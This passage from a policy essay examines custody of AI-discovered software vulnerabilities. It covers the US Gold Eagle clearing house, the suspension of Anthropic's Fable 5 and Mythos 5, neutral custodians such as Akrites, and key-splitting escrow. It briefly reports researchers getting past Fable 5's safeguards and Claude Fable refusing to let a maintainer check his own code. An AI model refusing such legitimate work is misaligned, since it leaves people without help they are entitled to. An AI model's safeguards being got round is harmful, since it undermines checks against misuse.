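4. Engineers from government and industry help with the repair, and the clearing house sends information about the flaw and its fix to software companies, agencies and infrastructure operators.

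Gold Eagle is also meant to look for flaws itself. A senior official said at the launch that it would use closed models, including Mythos, to do so.

The government did not name the companies taking part, although Anthropic had said it would take part. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not specified who would run daily operations, how Gold Eagle would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. Treasury has overall responsibility, but that doesn't settle who will run daily operations, since the intake platform belongs to a university institute and CISA has much of the expertise.

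Two weeks later, *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, listed further gaps, including how long findings would stay among participants and whether a software company could warn customers outside the programme. Project Glasswing's original confidentiality terms had raised the same problem. If Gold Eagle's participants can act on a flaw while everyone else waits, the government has replaced one closed group with another, though possibly a larger one.

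Gold Eagle also launched before the system was finished. It was already taking in vulnerabilities while its administrators were still creating a way to distribute them without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

### The record since July

The White House described Gold Eagle as a new model of cyber defence that would use frontier AI to stay ahead of adversaries (*White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, 2026). A month later, CISA's fact sheet of 14 August described it more modestly, as software for receiving and confirming AI-generated reports and removing duplicates. Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) covered it as the launch of a tool. CISA told people with ordinary reports to keep using VINCE.

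There appear to be no public figures for how many reports Gold Eagle has received, how many were duplicates or how many led to a patch, so its record cannot be compared with the reports and patches on Anthropic's dashboard. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for handling vulnerabilities, urged the government to measure repair times before and after the launch, since otherwise nobody would know whether the programme had helped.

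In August, Dan Lorenc of Chainguard told Cybersecurity Dive that people who find a flaw would not think of the clearing house first, though they might turn to it when they knew that something needed national coordination. The repair of PHP in October, which did need national coordination, offers indirect evidence on this point, because OpenAI still did most of the work of bringing people together.

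### Whether agencies may keep or use what they receive

The biggest gap in the order is that Section 2(d) neither allows nor forbids agencies to keep a report of a flaw secret or to use it to break into someone's systems. NSA, which hacks foreign networks and protects American ones, is one of the bodies Treasury had to consult in forming the clearing house. No later rule appears to separate Gold Eagle's repair work from NSA's offensive work.

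The existing safeguards depend on how the flaw reached the government:

- **An outsider reports it for repair.** The equities process exempts such reports from debate over keeping them if the government means to disclose them quickly. Where the 2015 information-sharing act applies, it also limits agencies to certain uses of what companies share, such as defending systems and investigating serious crimes.
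- **Gold Eagle finds it with its own scans.** The government has then discovered the flaw itself, so agencies can argue for keeping it in an ordinary equities review.
- **NSA finds it while testing a new model.** The same review applies. Section 3 also makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality and use, which could forbid offensive work, but the framework that should spell them out is secret.

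The 30-day window makes the third route important. Given how many zero-days Mythos Preview found in its first weeks, an agency with similar access could build a large stock of flaws before any partner began looking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the review as time for agencies to probe models for offensive and defensive uses. Three days after signing the order, Trump told national security agencies in a memorandum, NSPM-11, to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

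None of this is evidence that an agency has kept a Gold Eagle report to use for hacking. But companies deciding whether to send one can't rule it out, and foreign companies have particular reason to worry. The government could remove much of the doubt with a public rule that requires Gold Eagle to send every confirmed flaw to the maker of the affected product within a few days and bars NSA's offensive staff from seeing it before the patch is public. NSA would lose some potential tools, but the loss would be small because any flaw that an outsider has just reported is likely to be patched soon anyway.

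Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies might hesitate to tell the government about flaws that have no fix, because they didn't know what legal protection they would get. He was worried mostly about lawsuits and regulators rather than spies. The 2015 act was supposed to address this worry, but when Gold Eagle opened, Congress had extended the act only until 30 September 2026. A senior official told The Record that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without a renewal. Wiley Rein suggested that contracts with participants could provide some protection if the act lapsed or didn't fully cover Gold Eagle's work. But a contract binds only its parties, so it could not stop a customer from suing.

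### Theft, staffing and overstated promises

The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. Moussouris argued that a thief who breaks into one store of unpatched flaws no longer needs to hack a thousand software projects. She added that CISA had recently left keys to its cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months. Officials answered at the launch that they were designing the distribution system to prevent leaks, but they gave no details that an outsider could check.

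The longer the clearing house holds unpatched flaws, the more a thief could steal. If it passes a report to the maker in a day and the maker ships a patch within a week, a break-in yields little. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center lacked the funding for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. The institute replied that automation and AI would analyse and rank the reports before they reached its staff. That should speed up sorting, but someone still has to find the right maintainer, explain the flaw and negotiate a date. Anthropic has far more money than the center and still has thousands of confirmed findings that it hasn't reported.

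The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relies on existing budgets and that Treasury had not specifically asked for funds for the clearing house in the 2027 financial year. The lack of new money also weakens the promise to small operators, because a rural hospital may learn about a dangerous flaw sooner and still have nobody to install the patch.

Critics also questioned why Treasury was in charge. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which gives the department some connection to the subject, but researchers and software makers have worked with CISA and the CERT Coordination Center for years. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the software company Corridor, thought the government should rebuild CISA, which Congress had already given the job. The administration had cut CISA's staff and frozen many of its partnerships. CISA replied that it was helping to run Gold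 Eagle. Its involvement addresses the concern about expertise better than the concern about its reduced capacity.

Officials promised coordination "at a speed and scale never seen before", but Gold Eagle can coordinate scanning only among those who join. Researchers around the world will keep examining whatever they like and writing directly to maintainers. Moussouris thought it was more realistic to aim to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans. CISA's position is that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts rather than replacing them, which is much closer to her view than to the launch announcement.

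The sceptics were more hopeful about the end of the process, when a patch exists and operators need to hear about it. Lorenc said the government has a really important role in telling people about a vulnerability and how to respond. A factory that can't update a custom-built control system needs advice on isolating it, and a government that knows which attackers are targeting factories can say how urgent that is.

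Even there, a central ranking has limits. A flaw in a file-sharing program might be an emergency for a hospital that uses it to send scans but a minor matter for a bank that barely uses it. CISA gives federal agencies between three and 60 days to repair flaws, depending on the risk, but these deadlines generally don't bind private companies. Gold Eagle can advise a company to patch a flaw, but the company can decide to do something else first.

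It also cannot make developers submit their models. The Congressional Research Service said the voluntary review could have gaps if major developers declined, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. The definition is already too narrow because it excludes open models.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a stronger power. It sent Anthropic an export control directive barring foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's statement in LBC. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure it complied, three days after Fable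 5's general release.

The government cited national security without publishing details. According to PBS News, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told White House officials that Friday that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic understood this to be the government's reason. B2B News (2026) reported that Anthropic examined the demonstration and found that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without bypassing safeguards. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases.

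A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards could justify pausing public access, at least while officials checked how serious it was. The case for suspending Mythos 5 seems weaker, because only a small group of vetted partners could use it and it already had fewer safeguards for them. The directive took a defensive tool away from organisations that Anthropic had chosen because attacks on them could be catastrophic.

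The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that former officials and security experts questioned the decision, while David Sacks, who had recently left the administration, accused Anthropic of recklessness in releasing Fable 5. Reuters reported in *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) that the order had critics among both supporters and opponents of AI regulation. The administration relaxed the order some weeks later.

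Clause 3(c) did not prevent any of this, because it limits only how officials can interpret section 3. Section 5 of the same order preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and Commerce used one of those powers. The directive also gave the government more influence over who had access than the clause on choosing partners did. Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to US organisations, so foreign partners that had met Anthropic's own criteria had to wait.

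A cyber law expert, speaking anonymously to Bloomberg Government, feared that the episode would discourage cooperation. If Anthropic was right that the government had misjudged its model, other developers might not want to submit theirs for testing. The Congressional Research Service also suggested that Congress consider how such orders affect companies' willingness to comply with the voluntary scheme.

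Anthropic, at least, kept cooperating with the government. By mid-July it had committed to joining the clearing house and to giving federal officials advance access to its threat-intelligence reports, and by October the government was helping it vet applicants for its most sensitive access tier. Anthropic may have thought this cooperation worthwhile in itself. But it also knew by then that the government could force its newest models offline within days of their release, so it is hard to tell how voluntary the cooperation was.

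## The case for a neutral custodian

Every holder described so far can benefit from a flaw in ways other than fixing it. An AI developer can sell access to the model that found it. A software maker can keep quiet to protect its reputation, a security company can offer paying customers an early fix, and an intelligence agency can use the flaw to read a foreign ministry's email. Supporters of neutral custody would let a body whose only interest in the flaw is getting it fixed decide how long it stays secret and who hears of it early.

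The argument applies most strongly to AI developers, which do several jobs at once. In the older vulnerability market, a researcher found the bug, a bounty platform sorted the reports and the software's maker wrote the patch. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, noted that Project Glasswing made Anthropic the finder, the coordinator of disclosure and the gatekeeper of the model. If Anthropic gives one software maker more time to fix a flaw than another, no other party can overrule it. Anthropic conceded part of the point in April, when it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the right place for such work.

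A neutral custodian is useful when thousands of products need fixing and nobody is in charge of them all, as with a flaw like Meltdown or a weakness in a cryptographic method. Somebody has to decide which companies to tell first, and any company that took on the task would be choosing among its own customers, suppliers and rivals. A custodian adds little when a single maker can patch the flaw in a week, since that maker needs only the report.

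### What neutrality requires

A custodian with no use for a flaw could still serve one government or favour whoever pays it. Six conditions would make that harder:

- It has no offensive mission. Neither the custodian nor its parent organisation breaks into other people's systems, and it gives unpatched flaws to nobody who does.
- It has no trading or sales interest. It sells no security products, gives paying members no earlier fixes and holds no shares in the companies whose flaws it knows about.
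- Several funders pay for it, so that none of them can close it by leaving.
- It publishes its rules, including who qualifies for early notice, how long secrecy can last and how to appeal.
- Outsiders audit it, and they can check how long each report waited and who saw it.
- It treats countries equally. A hospital in Nairobi gets a warning on the same terms as one in Boston.

Some of these conditions conflict with secrecy. Equal treatment means telling more people, any of whom could leak, and each new funder may expect early notice in return. Even a custodian that met all six conditions would have an interest of its own, because its budget would depend on having flaws to manage. The audit of waiting times would be the main check on a custodian that held reports too long.

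### How existing bodies measure up

None of the best-known candidates meets all six conditions.

| Body | What it holds | Who pays | Main shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT Coordination Center | Reports of unpatched flaws | Mainly the US government | It depends on one state and has too few analysts |
| CVE programme | Identifying numbers and public records | The US government, through CISA | It has one funder and no role in repairs |
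| Zero Day Initiative | Unpatched flaws bought from researchers | Trend Micro, a security company | Its owner sells protection against the flaws |
| FIRST | Guidelines, but no flaws | Mainly its members | It can't enforce the guidelines |
| Akrites | Unpatched flaws in open-source software | Member companies and a Linux Foundation fund | Its funders also find flaws, sell fixes and compete with outsiders |

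The CERT Coordination Center comes closest to being a working custodian. It has no security product to sell, it doesn't hack anyone, and it publishes a guide for vulnerability finders, software makers and coordinators that begins with *CVD Quick Start*. But the US Department of Defense, which oversees NSA, sponsors the institute that runs the center. There is no public evidence that this has affected how the center handles reports, though a Chinese software maker could reasonably worry about the sponsorship.

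The CVE programme shows that a shared body can be useful while keeping almost nothing secret. It began in 1999 because security tools used different names for the same flaw. More than 450 organisations, many of them software makers, can now create records. If a maker ignores a report, the finder can still get a CVE number from an independent issuer and publish, as *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* explains.

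In April 2025 the CVE programme nearly stopped. MITRE, the non-profit that runs it, warned that administrative delays were about to cause its contract with the Department of Homeland Security to lapse. Within days, officials extended the contract to March 2026. *CVE at a Crossroads* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, 2025) found that the programme had no reserve funds and published little about its budget. Members of its own board complained that they couldn't see how it was funded. Some of them had formed a separate CVE Foundation in August 2024, which they announced after the contract nearly lapsed.

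The programme survived and was still publishing records in October 2026. ENISA has since joined CISA and MITRE in the top tier of organisations that oversee the issuers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST CEO Calls for Global CVE Collaboration amid AI Vulnerability Tsunami*. Europe therefore shares authority over the programme with the United States, though it may not share the cost.

Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative pays researchers for the flaws they find, which draws some reports away from brokers who would sell them to attackers. The company also uses the flaws to protect its customers while the product's maker works on a patch. Its filters needn't reveal the flaw to customers, but people who don't pay remain exposed for longer.

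FIRST, a worldwide association of incident response teams, has published guidelines for cases in which many companies have to fix the same flaw. It is subject to US law because it is incorporated in the United States, though its international membership makes it look more neutral than a US agency. In 2019, it suspended the Chinese company Huawei because of US export restrictions.

### Akrites and the paying members

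Open-source foundations have moved furthest towards shared custody, because their maintainers have the most to gain from fewer duplicate reports. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. OpenSSL, which much of the internet uses for encryption, went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to about 70, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026).

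The Linux Foundation set up Akrites in June 2026 to confirm vulnerability reports, merge duplicates and help with fixes (Linux Foundation, 2026). Its response team will also maintain critical packages that nobody else looks after. By late summer, Akrites had received thousands of reports, about 30% of them duplicates, and planned to open its platform in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*.

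Each member contributes one to ten engineers and pays a fee, and members who pay for higher tiers get more benefits. Of the 19 founding signatories, only Ericsson and Vodafone are headquartered outside the United States. The signatories include AI developers that find flaws, security companies that sell protection, and banks that trade securities. Experts from the member companies, rather than outside auditors, were to audit the platform's security.

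The members could also steer Akrites towards the software they use. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told the security company ReversingLabs that a library a bank never notices might be essential to an AI developer. Whether Akrites protects the public or mainly its founders will therefore depend on how it chooses "critical" projects. Akrites could ease this concern by publishing its method and letting outsiders nominate projects.

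Commercial clearing houses fail the test on sales more plainly. Chainguard's Athena gives its members fixes early and lets whoever submits a finding choose who can see it and how long it stays secret. IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell initially restricted the top tier of its service to financial companies. In *Security and Vendor response*, Saini accepted that publishing a patch can help attackers, but objected that organisations able to pay now get fixes first for software that everyone uses. Saini proposed measuring the time between a member receiving a fix and the public receiving it, and the share of findings that lead to a public fix, but no vendor published either figure.

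### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Many have called for cooperation on AI-discovered flaws, but few have worked out who should hold the details of a flaw before its patch is ready. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued in Fortune (2026) that Mythos showed why international institutions urgently needed to act together. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, called for a joint effort by governments, software companies, infrastructure operators and response teams. Her summary in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) focuses on faster repair rather than custody.

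The Eclipse Foundation, an open-source organisation based in Brussels, made a more specific proposal about three weeks after the US suspended foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It feared that a new coordination effort, which it didn't name but which closely resembles Akrites, would gather the world's unpatched open-source flaws under US jurisdiction. Eclipse Foundation's *We All Depend on Open Source* asks for three commitments:

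1. Several organisations in different places should coordinate repairs through shared rules, instead of sending everything to one repository.
2. Access to AI security tools should come with a binding promise of non-discrimination, so that no country's export order can switch them off for everyone else.
3. Support for maintainers and coordination of disclosure should be on neutral ground, with several parties jointly governing the custody of embargoed flaws.

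The foundation compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the United States helped create but which is based in Vienna and answers to many governments. The comparison supports the idea that a country can start an institution without owning it. It is less helpful on enforcement, because inspectors can count nuclear material but can't tell whether somebody has copied a vulnerability report. The non-discrimination promise would also have to come from governments, because Anthropic could have signed it in May and would still have had to obey the export directive in June.

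Leiserson and colleagues proposed a narrower international body, the Global Vulnerability Catalog, to succeed the CVE programme. Governments, charities and companies would fund it together, and non-US governments and people who create and use the records would share control. The catalog would only issue identifiers and maintain the records. National and regional programmes would build other services on top to suit local needs. When the US standards agency NIST asked in August 2026 how to modernise its own vulnerability database, the same three people responded with *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, which urged four structural changes to rebuild the CVE system.

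The catalog would meet the conditions on funding and equal treatment better than the CVE programme does. But it wouldn't hold secret reports, so somebody else would still have to decide who gets early notice.

In *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, Syed and Khan (2026) design a system for sharing decisions without pooling secrets. The organisations that find and reproduce a flaw keep the sensitive evidence themselves. A shared log records only that somebody submitted, checked or approved something. Each approval covers an exact text, a list of recipients and an expiry date, and changing any of these cancels the approval. AI systems can summarise evidence or suggest recipients, but they can't give approval on a human's behalf.

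Syed and Khan tested the approval software on 675 invented cases. It accepted all 25 valid requests and rejected all 650 invalid ones. When they removed the rule that checkers must come from independent organisations, the software accepted 50 invalid requests. The test shows that the software follows its rules and that the independence rule matters. Syed and Khan acknowledge that it doesn't show that the system would get real flaws fixed sooner.

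### Hashes and timed release

Technical tools can reduce how much anyone has to trust a custodian. Anthropic already uses hashes to prove that it had a report. It publishes a hash, computed with the standard SHA-3-512 method, as soon as an outside security firm has confirmed a finding, according to its *Disclosure ledger*. With a custodian, the finder would send in the sealed report and its hash, and the custodian would publish the hash with the date and give the finder a signed receipt. Once the report was public, an auditor could check it against the hash and work out how long the custodian had held it.

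A matching hash doesn't prove that the finder was the first to discover the flaw, or that nobody used it in the meantime. A dishonest finder could also publish hashes of hundreds of guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic's ledger makes this harder by keeping withdrawn entries on display with the date and reason, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*.

In escrow, the finder gives a sealed report to a third party with conditions for opening it. The condition may be a date, such as 90 days after the report. An ordinary custodian could still leak the report early or never release it. Timed encryption removes most of that discretion:

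1. The finder encrypts the report with a random key and gives the key to the maker, which can read the report immediately.
2. The finder locks another copy of the key to a future date, using a public beacon. The beacon is a group of servers that jointly publish a new digital signature every few seconds.
3. The finder stores the encrypted report and the locked key in several public places.
4. On the chosen date the beacon publishes the signature that unlocks the key, and anyone can read the report.

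With timed encryption, neither the maker nor the finder can stop or postpone the release once encrypted copies are public, even if a maker of power-grid equipment needs another month. Timed encryption is therefore best used as a final limit on secrecy, perhaps at 180 days, while people decide whether to publish earlier.

### One report in a three-of-five escrow

Those earlier decisions need not depend on one custodian. The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to split a key among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can rebuild it, while fewer than *k* learn nothing about it. For a three-of-five split, the finder makes the key one of the numbers in the formula for a curve and gives each holder one point on the curve. It takes three points to determine the curve, so any three holders can recover the key together.

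A toy example uses the number 42 as the key and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97. The finder picks two random numbers, 7 and 3, and computes

share for holder *x* = 42 + 7*x* + 3*x*²

which gives the five holders 52, 68, 90, 21 and 55. If holders 1, 3 and 4 agree to open the report, they compute 2 × 52 − 2 × 90 + 21 = −55, and adding 97 gives 42. The multipliers 2, −2 and 1 depend only on which holders take part. Holders 1 and 3 alone can't narrow down the key, because for each of the 97 possible keys there is exactly one curve through their two points. Real keys are far too long to guess.

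Suppose that a model finds a way to log in without a password to the remote-access gateway from the equities example, and that the five holders are response organisations in the United States, Germany, Japan, Brazil and Kenya.

| Day | What happens | Who can read the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The finder sends the report to the maker, publishes its hash, and gives each holder an encrypted copy and one share of the key | Finder and maker |
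| 3 | A security firm confirms the flaw and tells the holders how severe it is, but not how it works | Finder, maker and firm |
| 20 | A company that runs gateways for 400 hospitals qualifies for early notice, but the maker wants to tell only its largest customers. Germany, Japan and Brazil send the company their shares | The hospital company too |
| 24 | A US court orders the American holder to hand over its share | Nobody new, since one share reveals nothing |
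| 41 | The maker releases the patch | The same parties, though attackers can study the patch |
| 48 | Three holders publish their shares, and anyone can check the report against the hash | Everyone |

If attacks had begun on day 10, any three holders could have published immediately. The holders don't need to read the report before it becomes public, but they must trust the security firm's description of it.

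Splitting the key makes theft from the holders much less likely to succeed. If each holder independently has a 5% chance of a break-in during the embargo, the chance that thieves get at least three shares is about 0.1%. If each holder had a full copy instead, the chance of at least one theft would be about 23%. But the break-ins might not be independent. Akrites is building its platform on VINCE, the same software that receives reports for Gold Eagle and the CERT Coordination Center. If the holders all used VINCE, one attack could compromise them all.

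A higher threshold makes leaks harder but reduces the number of holders needed to block publication. Moving from a three-of-five split to a four-of-five split raises the number needed to open a report from three to four and lowers the number needed to keep it shut from three to two.

The holders could also make contradictory decisions. Two groups of three among five holders may share only one member, and if that member is dishonest, the groups could approve two different publication dates. Syed and Khan avoid this in their log by requiring 2*f* + 1 approvals from 3*f* + 1 organisations, where *f* is the number that might be dishonest. With four organisations and one of them dishonest, every decision needs three approvals. Any two groups of three then share at least two members, at least one of whom is honest and would refuse to approve both decisions.

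The finder and the maker still know about the flaw. The AI developer still has the report, and its model could probably find the flaw again. Split custody limits what the holders can do and lets outsiders get a warning that the maker might not give them, but only contracts or laws can stop the finder and the maker from misusing what they know.

### Thieves and host states

Akrites describes an undisclosed flaw in a widely used package as "in effect, a weapon" and warns that every additional holder makes a leak more likely. A neutral custodian would be another holder, but supporters can answer that it should keep only metadata, such as a hash, a severity rating and a few dates, while the finder and the maker keep the report.

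Even metadata can help an attacker who has a capable model. When Anthropic searched OpenBSD with Mythos Preview, a thousand runs cost less than $20,000, and the run that found one critical flaw cost under $50, according to the Internet Governance Project. An attacker who learns that a particular project has a critical unpatched flaw knows where such a search is likely to succeed. The custodian can leave out the project's name, as Anthropic's public ledger does before disclosure, but then the custodian can't tell which reports are duplicates. Hashes won't help, because two finders will describe the same flaw in different words. A custodian that holds only metadata is therefore better suited to auditing delays than to coordinating repairs.

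A host country can also force a custodian to hand over reports or to exclude foreigners, which is why the Eclipse Foundation wants several custodians on neutral ground. Regional custodians would help if each held only the reports for makers in its own region, or one share of a split key. If each held a full copy, any one of their governments could obtain all the reports. Splitting a key across countries works less well if three of the holders are in allied countries whose courts cooperate.

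Unlike a private foundation, an organisation created by treaty would usually have legal immunity in its host country. But treaties take time. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953 and it opened in 1957, while GLM 5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits after four months. Even a treaty body couldn't stop governments from getting information about flaws from product makers instead, and China already requires makers to report flaws to the government within two days.

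### Funding and delay

Competing AI developers and cloud companies already back Akrites, which disproves the simplest version of the claim that rivals won't pay for a shared custodian. But the amounts are more discouraging. The Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, which belong to five corporate groups. IBM and Red Hat committed $5 billion, 400 times as much, to Lightwell, which gives them something to sell.

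Companies might keep paying if the custodian did something they couldn't do alone. Removing duplicate reports could be such a service, because no company can see all its rivals' reports. The Internet Governance Project cites the Conficker Working Group, which companies formed to fight a computer worm, as a security club that lasted beyond its formation. Makers and AI developers could pay a fixed share based on their size. A fee for each report would be simpler, but it would penalize finders for reporting.

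A custodian could also slow repairs. Jonathan Corbet, a longtime Linux journalist, argued that flaws that language models can find are not really secret, so Akrites' emphasis on confidentiality might delay fixes and make things worse. Clearing houses don't improve security if they collect more flaws than they can get fixed, according to an article in CyberScoop.

Francis Perron, who directs Akrites' response team, wrote that the team would normally confirm a finding, remove duplicates and prepare a patch before any disclosure. Perron (2026) explained in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* that Akrites will try to involve maintainers early. Checking findings first spares volunteers from bad reports, but they may wait longer to hear about real flaws. By the rough figures used earlier for the government's 30-day window, a defender who starts immediately gets the average patch onto about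 55% of machines before a rival model appears. If a custodian takes a week to pass on the report, that falls to about 49%.

Finders could avoid most of this delay by sending confirmed reports to the maker and the custodian on the same day. The custodian would then merge duplicates and decide who else needs a warning while the maker works on the patch. Overloaded maintainers could choose to accept the delay and receive reports only after the custodian had sorted them.

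## The case for ending secrecy quickly

Even under fair rules, a developer, government or neutral custodian that keeps a flaw secret may be unable to stop a stranger from finding it, an employee from selling it or a partner from talking about it too soon. Some security researchers therefore conclude that nobody should keep such knowledge secret for long. They want finders to publish within days or weeks, even if the maker isn't ready, and defenders everywhere to have the findings and the AI tools that produced them.

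The dispute over disclosing flaws is about how soon secrecy starts to help attackers more than users. Hardly anyone now proposes publishing every flaw on the day someone finds it.

### The full-disclosure argument

In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs publicly picked two of the most trusted locks in Britain. Critics complained that such demonstrations taught burglars to pick locks. A treatise based on his work answered that burglars already knew far more than honest people could teach them.

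Subscribers to the Bugtraq mailing list made the same case about software in the 1990s and called the practice full disclosure. Publication shamed software makers and let users switch off a vulnerable feature or move to another product. If attackers already knew about the flaw, publishing it did users little additional harm and gave them a chance to defend themselves.

Software makers answered that most attackers don't find flaws themselves. In 2001, after worms such as Code Red had spread through published flaws, Scott Culp of Microsoft's Security Response Center called full disclosure "information anarchy". Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw that Code Red used, but many customers hadn't installed it.

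*Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* asked whether looking for flaws was worthwhile. If nobody else would have found a flaw, finding and publishing it creates a danger users would not otherwise have faced. Both sides therefore needed to know how often a second person finds the same flaw, but researchers had hardly measured this before 2017.

### Two estimates from 2017

In March 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study of 207 exploits that a private research group had developed between 2002 and 2016. About 40% of the underlying flaws had since become public. The study is the source of the 5.7% estimate that Lbath and colleagues cite, which is the chance that an outsider would find and reveal a given flaw in the first year. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, reported that the chance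 in the first 90 days was under 1%.

The average flaw stayed private for 6.9 years, though a quarter lasted less than 1.51 years and another quarter more than 9.5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017). Clary thought the results suggested that US agencies were stockpiling about the right number of flaws. But Logan Brown, whose company sold zero-days, said in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that in his experience the average was closer to one year.

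*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rate of rediscovery using different data. It covered more than 2,600 reported flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, and counted a flaw as rediscovered when two different parties had reported it. The overall rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

These are corrected figures. The first version put the rate at 15% to 20%, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*, but Google's own testing software had filed many of the Chrome duplicates automatically. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) explained the mistake and withdrew a claim about how many of the NSA's secret flaws other people would find, because they had no data on which flaws the NSA held.

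The two teams measured different things. RAND studied flaws that a group kept secret to use or sell, and the group probably preferred flaws that were hard to find. Herr and colleagues studied products whose makers pay for reports, which attracts many searchers. When the two teams presented their work together, Herr and Ablon (2017) pointed out in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that the period also matters. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first disclosure, so over 6% of Chrome flaws had a second finder within that month. Rediscoveries cluster early partly because people stop reporting a flaw once the maker has fixed it.

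Neither study could include cases in which a foreign spy agency found the same flaw and kept it secret. The difference between their results still mattered for policy. Herr told CyberScoop that if rediscovery was as common as his team had found, governments should keep fewer flaws secret or scrutinise those decisions more aggressively.

### Four finders of one PHP flaw

In 2026 four companies found the same flaw in PHP within ten weeks, although it had been in the code for 14 years.

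| Date | Finder | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer | Noticed the first signs while fixing another problem, but knew of no way to attack it |
| 11 August 2026 | Calif | Reported a working attack |
| 11 August 2026 | OpenAI | Reported the same root cause independently |
| 19 August 2026 | Wiz | Found the flaw, and reported it five days later |
| 16 October 2026 | Chainguard | Found it in one night, after a tip that something was coming in PHP |

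The August reports appear in The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), and Willison (2026) reproduced Wiz's timeline. Wiz used Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Calif had used. Because both companies used GPT-5.6 Sol, this is weaker evidence of independent discovery, but an attacker can use that model too.

One widely reported flaw is weak evidence about the thousands of others, especially since companies were paying unusual attention to PHP that summer. A scan by a capable model also doesn't always lead to a repair. The PHP Foundation had arranged a scan of PHP with Anthropic's Mythos earlier in the year, but it made this flaw its top priority only after the August reports.

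The number of searchers matters as much as their skill. Suppose each scan of a program has only a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw. If 50 parties scan independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Cheap models make it plausible that this many parties would search.

### Finding a flaw from a rumour

A searcher who knows roughly where to look needs much less luck. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who maintains software for the OCaml programming language, received a private report of a flaw in cohttp, a library for building web servers. Before examining the proposed fix in detail, he asked his own AI agents to look for similar problems.

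In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) reports that Claude Fable refused to help him check code he maintains because he wasn't a member of Project Glasswing. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed and found several related flaws. His agent then produced a working attack against his own test server in under a minute. Anthropic's restriction stopped a maintainer from using Claude to check his own code, but it didn't stop anyone who used the open model.

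Madhavapeddy then posted his fix publicly for other developers to review, a process that normally takes a few days. About ten minutes later, his website began receiving requests that matched the flaw. Automated scanners try common attacks on every public server, so the timing could be a coincidence, but he thought it more likely that someone was watching public code for security fixes.

Chainguard's discovery in October supports him. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, as saying that it used a frontier model with a basic prompt to find bad vulnerabilities in PHP. The tip had supplied little more than the software's name and the fact that something serious was coming. In an older experiment that Madhavapeddy cites, Fang and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent 15 known flaws to attack. It exploited 13 when given their public descriptions and one without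 them.

If attackers need only a hint, a partial warning, such as a safer gateway setting sent to hospitals, may help them almost as much as full publication. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relays Simon Willison's comment that open-source embargo practices no longer seem to fit how quickly models find flaws.

But this doesn't necessarily mean that finders should publish sooner. Madhavapeddy's proposals include developing fixes in private, releasing updates continuously and having network companies block attacks on unpatched servers. Developing fixes in private would make the secrecy stricter, even if it were also shorter. His experience is better evidence against embargoes during which hints leak for months than against all embargoes.

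### How soon attacks begin

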